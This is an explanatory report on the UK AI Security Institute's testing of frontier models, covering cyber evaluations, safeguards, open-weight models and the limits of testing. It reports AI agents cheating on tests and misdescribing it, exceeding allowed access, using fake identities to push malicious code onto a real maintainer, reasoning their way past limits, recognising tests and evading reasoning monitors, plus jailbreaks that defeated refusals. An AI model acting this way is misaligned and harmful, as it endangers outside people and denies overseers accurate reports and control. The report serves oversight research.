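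AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals as well as faults in how models used their tools. People cannot read that many for every model, so AISI has built software to search them. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which AISI had found in all its cyber capability evaluations by July 2026.

Models do not behave the same way every time, so testers repeat each task. More repeats give a better estimate but cost more. AISI's free tool optstop keeps running the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. Another AISI tool, HiBayES, accounts for the structure of a test. For instance, success on ten tasks that all require the same skill is weaker evidence of broad ability than success on ten unrelated tasks.

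### Inspect

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a software framework it wrote and made public in April 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, chooses the tools and prompts for the model, and decides how to score the results. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, runs any tools the model calls, scores the results and keeps a record. The tester can give the same tasks to a different model without rewriting them, which makes models easier to compare.

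Anyone can use Inspect, and AISI has published dozens of ready-made tests for it. Other governments, companies and academics can therefore check the basic method or build on it. But the institute keeps many of its cyber tasks private, so outsiders cannot fully repeat those tests.

### Reporting and publication

AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release. It might point out an attack that the safeguards failed to stop, or a subject where the model complied with openly harmful requests. It tries to give enough detail for the developer to trust and act on the results without revealing its whole method. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security.

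The public may see much less. AISI sometimes publishes a detailed report, such as the one on o1, which US AISI (2024), CAISI's predecessor, also issued. For other models it publishes a short post about one kind of ability. AISI's 2024 account set no rule for which results to publish, so the absence of a report does not mean that AISI found nothing wrong or did not test the model.

### Why a computing budget changes the score

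AISI limits how much computing power a model can use on each task, usually by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A model must stop when it reaches the limit, even if it is close to an answer. Until recently, the limit made little difference because models tended to get stuck early. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that this changed with models released from November 2025.

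In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far larger token budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. For example, if an increase from 5 million to 10 million tokens added three percentage points, another three would take 10 million more tokens, and the next three would take 20 million more.

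An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $3,900. This is small relative to AISI's budget, though the total grows with harder tasks, more models and repeated rounds of elicitation. Many criminals could also afford it, which is a good reason not to test only with small budgets.

In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* used time horizons to show the size of the effect. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

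| Measure on AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Time horizon of one recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

A low token limit affects results most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. In cyber-security and software engineering, AISI found that when a task took a person twice as long, an agent needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied widely. One of its simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would have suggested that no model could complete it.

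Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so the limit affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them at 50 million tokens. If horizons doubled every five months in tests with a smaller budget, they would double about every three months at 50 million tokens.

Testers have to help a model use the extra tokens, because a long task can exceed the amount of text it can handle at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI's technical paper, describes a method called compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the work with a summary once the text passes 130,000 tokens. The researchers also let models submit up to 999 answers to a task, but stopped a model early if it kept submitting essentially the same answer. The resulting scores reflect what a model can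 eventually achieve, which may be much better than its first answer.

Extra computing power does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only in cyber-security and software engineering, so it may not hold in biology.

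Evaluators also need to decide when to stop spending. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten attempts at $10 each with two successes would cost $50 per success. This figure normally falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises when models use the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what an attacker might pay, but it can miss rarer and more expensive successes, which matter if one attack could cause great damage.

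### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that the company considered the model too powerful for general release. AISI published its test results by 20 April, so it had access before any general release.

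It is less clear whether AISI had the model before the announcement. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the institute received "early access", which could mean before the announcement or only before a wider release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives no date for access. AISI published the evaluation two weeks after the announcement, which would have been just long enough for its quick tests, so the timing is consistent with access before or after the announcement.

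The testers first used capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the two harder levels, the model had five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, these tasks test individual skills, and a real attack requires combining many of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to carry out the attack. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts.

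The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts with the same budget. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts that completed all 32 steps. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably it can do so. By a standard statistical method, that result is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected better results from a larger token budget.

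Mythos Preview failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so the test provided little evidence of its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). Shah reports that it completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, could be partly chance, but even one success on Cooling Tower shows that the newer version can complete it.

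The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they lacked common protections, such as defensive software and staff trying to stop an attack. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

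This is a lower bound on the model's ability in a particular set-up, provided it solved the tasks as the testers intended. It does not show whether Anthropic was right to hold the model back. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI can establish that two models have similar abilities, but whether to release either one also depends on its safeguards, who can use it and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

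Even if Mythos Preview had failed every task, the tests would not have shown that it was safe. It might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools, and the cyber tests did not measure whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

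## What has UK testing found and changed?

UK testing has given the public detailed evidence of how quickly frontier models are gaining dangerous abilities. It has also helped some developers strengthen their safeguards. There is much less evidence that AISI's findings have changed whether or when a company released a model. AISI's specialists have also helped government departments find weaknesses in their software.

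### What AISI had found by the end of 2025

AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the first public summary of the results, compares the models with trained professionals in several fields but does not name the models or their developers.

| Task | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% success |
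| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | 60% above them |
| Troubleshooting laboratory experiments | First model to beat experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% success for two models |

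The biology and laboratory figures are relative to the experts' scores. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% above them would score about 61%. On the troubleshooting questions, which ask what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, experts scored 44% and the most advanced models scored a little over 80%.

Expert scores matter less for security than whether a model helps someone with no training. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who used only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with models would have. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9, but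 even the low end is a large effect.

A feasible plan is far from a working virus. AISI also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation could partly reflect motivation, since keen participants may consult the model more and also work harder. AISI gave few details of these studies.

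The models of 2025 also had weaknesses. They could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to join them in the right order. On the self-replication tasks, they were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. AISI found no sign that models tried to copy themselves without being told to.

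AISI also studied ordinary use of AI. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. About 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, chatbots and internet searches had almost the same effect on people's political knowledge, though other researchers have found more harmful effects.

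### Faster progress in 2026

Some of the 2025 figures were out of date within months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that by February the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold.

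The newer estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The older estimate went back to 2023, so part of the difference may come from leaving out a slower period. But no single model explains the result, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when AISI left out one model at a time.

Two models that appeared in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks included six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts.

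These scores were too high for the tasks to measure how much further the models could go. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it had few human timings for the six longest. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but the acceleration is easier to believe because METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI completes software tasks, found something similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's results.

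METR's trend also suggests that AISI's software figures are out of date. At that rate, the length of software task a model can complete would have grown about fivefold between mid-2025 and May 2026, so the 40% success rate on hour-long tasks is best read as a measure of 2025 models.

AISI had not published a similar update of its biology or self-replication figures by late October 2026. Other tests suggest that models are still well ahead of specialists in at least one area of biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 56% on questions about problems in virology experiments. Virology experts averaged 22%. The non-profit SecureBio wrote the questions, so the result does not extend AISI's trend.

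### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and included AISI's findings in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. AISI had designed a new test for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. It designed the test after AI agents had tried such attacks on real open-source projects.

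One of those cases happened during AISI's own testing in the summer of 2026. AISI later disclosed that an agent had invented online identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In the new test, AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra acted maliciously outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, created fake identities, and made honest contributions first to gain the developers' trust.

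Astra attacked outside targets far less often, in only two of 500 runs, when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. Companies that use such agents can therefore easily reduce the risk by stating what the agent may not do. But even a rate of 0.4% would produce many attacks if enough people ran the model on similar tasks.

Astra often asked the user for permission before taking certain actions. In 27% of cases it went ahead after only automated replies, and it sometimes recognised that they were automated. It also frequently considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its targets are fake, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

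OpenAI's own tests gave more favourable results. In one, OpenAI planted a vulnerable system that the model had no permission to attack. It found that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the system in almost 60% of cases and Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because AISI tested a situation that OpenAI's exercise did not cover, and a model that respects one boundary may still cross another.

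AISI also looked at how easily people could supervise Astra. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning leaves them less to read. AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems and did not let it write out its reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes.

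Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, following AISI's instructions about this in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and it warned that the model might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning also revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, which supports the general concern.

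### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restrictions on the best closed models give defenders time to prepare only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. In December 2025, AISI used other organisations' data to put the general gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. AISI's own later estimate for cyber-security, published in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

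AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the earlier closed model that an open model matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The gap has probably narrowed, but the size of the change is uncertain because the old and new ranges overlap and AISI published 2026 results for only two open models.

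The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was weaker on long attacks but extremely cheap. On tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task at its developer's advertised price, compared with $12.50 for Opus. Low prices let attackers afford many more attempts. DeepSeek's safeguards were also little obstacle, since it refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got round the refusals by asking again.

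If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been expected between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its results could not show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps of that April. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

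AISI has also studied protections that developers could build into open-weight models during training. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was effective and left other abilities largely intact. But the protection might not survive fine-tuning.

### Have developers fixed what AISI found?

Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged weaknesses found by the British and American institutes. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reports that the institutes found them through tests before release and continuing work afterwards. The companies published their accounts in September 2025, alongside a statement from AISI.

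Anthropic's account gives the clearer evidence that AISI helped bring about an improvement. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the work led to "key findings" that helped Anthropic strengthen its tools against malicious use. Both institutes had tested several successive versions. Anthropic credits them together, so it is hard to separate AISI's share from CAISI's.

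The fastest documented repair came from US testing, not AISI's. CAISI combined several methods of attack to find a set of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them, which shows how quickly a developer can act on a government tester's report.

In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said that AISI worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". Published accounts support the claim that developers have fixed some vulnerabilities, but they do not show what proportion of AISI's findings led to a fix or how many fixes came before release.

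AISI's best measure of better safeguards is how long an expert takes to defeat them. Its December 2025 report compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The tester defeated the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a public attack. The second system's took more than seven hours, and the tester had to invent a new attack. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

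The seven hours measure the skilled work needed to break the safeguards, so they do not show how many weeks or months a repair lasts. AISI does not name the two systems, which may come from different companies. If they do, the comparison does not show one company improving after AISI's advice. Skilled labour may also become less of an obstacle, because AISI's automated method for finding jailbreaks worked against the best-defended systems.

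Developers deserve most of the credit for the improvement. AISI attributes it to several companies adding layers of protection, including new safety training and real-time monitoring of conversations, and working harder to find and fix jailbreaks. AISI's tests contribute mainly to the work on jailbreaks. Despite the improvement, by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested.

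The improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks, and a single model could be well defended against requests about biological weapons but much weaker in other areas. In AISI's data, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The most advanced model therefore does not necessarily have the best safeguards, which is a good reason to test safeguards separately.

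AISI is now one of several outside testers. For Astra's safeguards, OpenAI describes work by SecureBio and four private organisations but does not list AISI. The private testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also ran its own automated attacks, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. A public institute would struggle to match this effort for every model, so it can probably add more by testing what developers have overlooked.

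AISI reported that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyber exercises. Customers see these summaries instead of the full reasoning, so they would find it harder to monitor the model if this continued after release. OpenAI included the warning in its account of AISI's tests but did not say there whether it had fixed the problem.

### Has AISI changed a release decision?

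The main public records of AISI's work describe no launch that was delayed, limited or cancelled because of it. AISI's December 2025 report covers abilities and safeguards but describes no case in which a company changed its release plans. Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview, and the public record does not show whether AISI's results influenced that decision.

According to OpenAI's account of Astra, an internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reserved some advanced cyber uses for vetted customers because it judged that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* bases that judgment on the company's own investigation, in which the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI does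 not attribute the restriction to AISI.

OpenAI also launched Astra without waiting for AISI to finish its work. AISI had limited time with the model and could not complete its tests of how easily monitors could follow it when it worked as an agent. It was also still studying the simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI did publish the results in some detail.

Because AISI reports to developers privately, the lack of a known case in which its testing delayed a launch is hard to interpret. Suppose AISI found a serious jailbreak a week before a planned launch and the developer took ten days to fix it. Neither would have to announce the delay, and if the launch date had never been public, outsiders would have no reason to suspect one.

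Developers and AISI also have reasons to stay quiet. A developer may prefer to present a delay as its own caution, since admitting that a government found the problem could worry customers. AISI would risk losing its access if it embarrassed a developer. But AISI and its ministers would benefit from showing Parliament a clear success, so if there had been many, one might expect them to have given at least an anonymous example. Their silence is weak evidence that large changes are rare, and almost no evidence about how often small ones happen.

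Repairs and release decisions also overlap, because a developer that strengthens a safeguard before launch has changed what it releases, even if it keeps to the planned date. Anthropic's account suggests that AISI has had this kind of influence. To show more than that, a developer would need to publish when AISI received a model, which serious weaknesses AISI reported and what the developer changed before launch. It could publish most of this without describing the attacks.

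### How has the government used AISI's work?

The most concrete results inside government come from cyber defence. The Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that two pilots using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. AISI contributed to this work, but other public bodies and the departments' own staff did much of it.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes the pilot that shows the division of labour most clearly. The centre, a partnership between DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), led the pilot. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with teams from nine government organisations, which met weekly to search the government's published code for weaknesses. The teams built their own tools around the models, and people checked the important findings.

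They made 407 findings in a month using £13,000 worth of tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries. Not every finding was a new danger, because departments already knew about some weaknesses and had protected against them. Other findings were serious. In one case, an outsider could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed code change and made an automated system run it as a command. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

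The pilot tested whether a model's hacking skill is useful to defenders working on real systems, which AISI's evaluations cannot show. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that how teams organised the work mattered more than which leading model they used, as AISI's research had suggested. It also found that models flagged possible weaknesses much faster than people could check them. A second phase will include more departments and private code.

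AISI has done similar work on its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used frontier models to look for mistakes in the settings of AISI's research platform. Developers also benefit directly, because AISI tests their models on that platform.

AISI's influence on policy is harder to trace. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings will "inform policy decisions" and guide work with developers, but these are intended uses. AISI does have access to ministers. In December 2025, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. It also shares its estimates of cyber progress with the NCSC, which publishes advice for businesses.

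The measures the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 match several of AISI's concerns. Ministers planned to look at how organisations could report near misses and to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover AI systems that escape human control. AISI and the NCSC were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. AISI probably had some influence on these plans, since the announcement came soon after it disclosed its own incident and the Astra results. But wider events, including attacks by AI agents outside AISI's tests, could have prompted the same plans.

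Other countries can use much of AISI's work for free. Besides Inspect and its transcript software, AISI has published tools for testing whether people can keep control of an AI agent. It signed an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to work together on evaluation methods, issued a joint statement with Germany in June and met other members of an international testing network in Seoul in July. This cooperation shows that foreign governments value AISI's expertise, but AISI has not published figures on how many governments use its tools.

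## How far can the tests be trusted?

AISI's tests are better evidence that a model can do something dangerous than that it cannot or will not. Models sometimes cheat, which can make them look more capable than they are. They can also often recognise a test, and may behave better during it than they otherwise would. AISI also depends on developers to give it time with the right version of a model. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people outside the exercise.

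### Cheating

Every model that AISI had checked for cheating by July 2026 tried to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tests, although AISI had not prompted any of them to do so. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside the scope or rules of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut. For example, a model told to break into one simulated computer cheats if it searches the internet for the answer or attacks the machine that runs the test. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

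AISI used another AI model to search the records of each run for attempts to cheat. The Decoder reports that this monitor flagged attempts in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), the highest. The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

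A model that cheats successfully on a task raises its score without showing the ability the task was meant to measure. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 runs but cheats in ten of those 60. Counting the ten as failures gives a score of 50%, while leaving them out gives 50 successes in 90 runs, or 56%. Neither figure is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the ten honestly without the shortcut. The distortion matters most on the hardest tasks, where a few false successes could suggest an ability the model lacks.

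Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

To catch cheating, AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This is a reasonable defence of the published scores, but it does not cover results that AISI sends only to developers, and reviewers can miss cheating. CAISI found several successful cheats on coding and cyber tests when it searched its old transcripts with a new tool. AISI says cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it expects transcript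 reviews to become harder as models improve.

### The July 2026 incident

In one case in the cheating study, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI published the study on 21 July 2026. A more serious incident began four days later, when agents in another cyber test started acting against people and organisations that had no connection to the test.

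AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model, and GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
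| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, the one that used invented identities to press an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Agents also tried to contact other real people, in some cases sending them harmful code, and one left public messages that later agents found and used.

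AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. It notified those affected and published its report on 4 August.

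AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they did not break out of a sealed test environment. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it appear impossible within the rules. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the rules in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

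AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. This is harder to excuse because AISI already knew from the earlier case that a model given an impossible task might reach out through the internet. But other evaluators made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests built by a partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a faulty set-up had connected it.

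AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it reported that it had made the three changes it promised in August:

- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring that watches a test as it runs
- a reassessment of how it designs tests and the environments they run in

It could then resume most of its evaluation work. It called the changes a first phase and said more remained to be done. In August it had also begun auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and in October it was sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review.

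### What the agent knew

Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. If it had good reason to believe this, the incident would be mainly a failure of test design. After its security work, AISI (2026) therefore studied the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation just before the attack. Long-running agents work from summaries of what they have already done, so the researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue in a fully simulated environment, or asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

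After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it was working on the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Twenty-five samples are too few to give a precise rate, and an operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, but the model had the information it needed to stop.

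The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

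Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked simply whether the maintainer was real. Even so, this is a serious problem for any test that relies on questions, because an evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 about the situation would have concluded that its judgement was sound.

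A model's bad reasoning can also mislead the people or software monitoring it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. It might behave well because it expects someone to judge it, or badly because it thinks nothing it does has real consequences. It could also hold back on purpose in a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

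*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two AISI researchers among its authors, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was shown transcripts drawn from 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked which kind it was reading. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

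These figures measure how well models can spot a test when asked, not how often they think about being tested unprompted. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning is also an incomplete measure, since the model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Test environments can contain more clues than their designers expect. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent that it had placed in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

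Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do. It also describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Evaluators could use this method to check a suspiciously good result, but they would need access to the model's internals.

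OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests, so the favourable result is weaker evidence than the same result from a model that showed no sign of recognising them.

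The same doubt applies to AISI's study of the July incident. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack the maintainer in any of the simulations, a clear improvement on earlier Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether test awareness or better training explains the improvement in newer models.

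Evaluators can also end up with no usable result when a model recognises a test. AISI dropped GPT-6 Astra from its reconstruction of the incident because the model recognised the simulation too often. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to know it was being tested.

AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Because good results are also doubted, it is hard for a model to pass, which developers might consider unfair. The July incident supports AISI's advice, since Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real people. AISI is also trying to make its simulations more realistic, though better models may learn to recognise those too.

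### Limited time, different versions and new tools

Short access periods make the other problems worse. AISI had too little time with GPT-6 Astra to finish some of its tests before launch. It also warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify the results of the tests they do finish. A team with two weeks may have to choose between running more tests and reading the transcripts of those it has already run.

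The model AISI tests may also differ from the one the public gets. AISI's alignment tests in November 2025 included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic could still have changed before launch. Small differences between versions can matter. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial attack that the first version had failed in every attempt.

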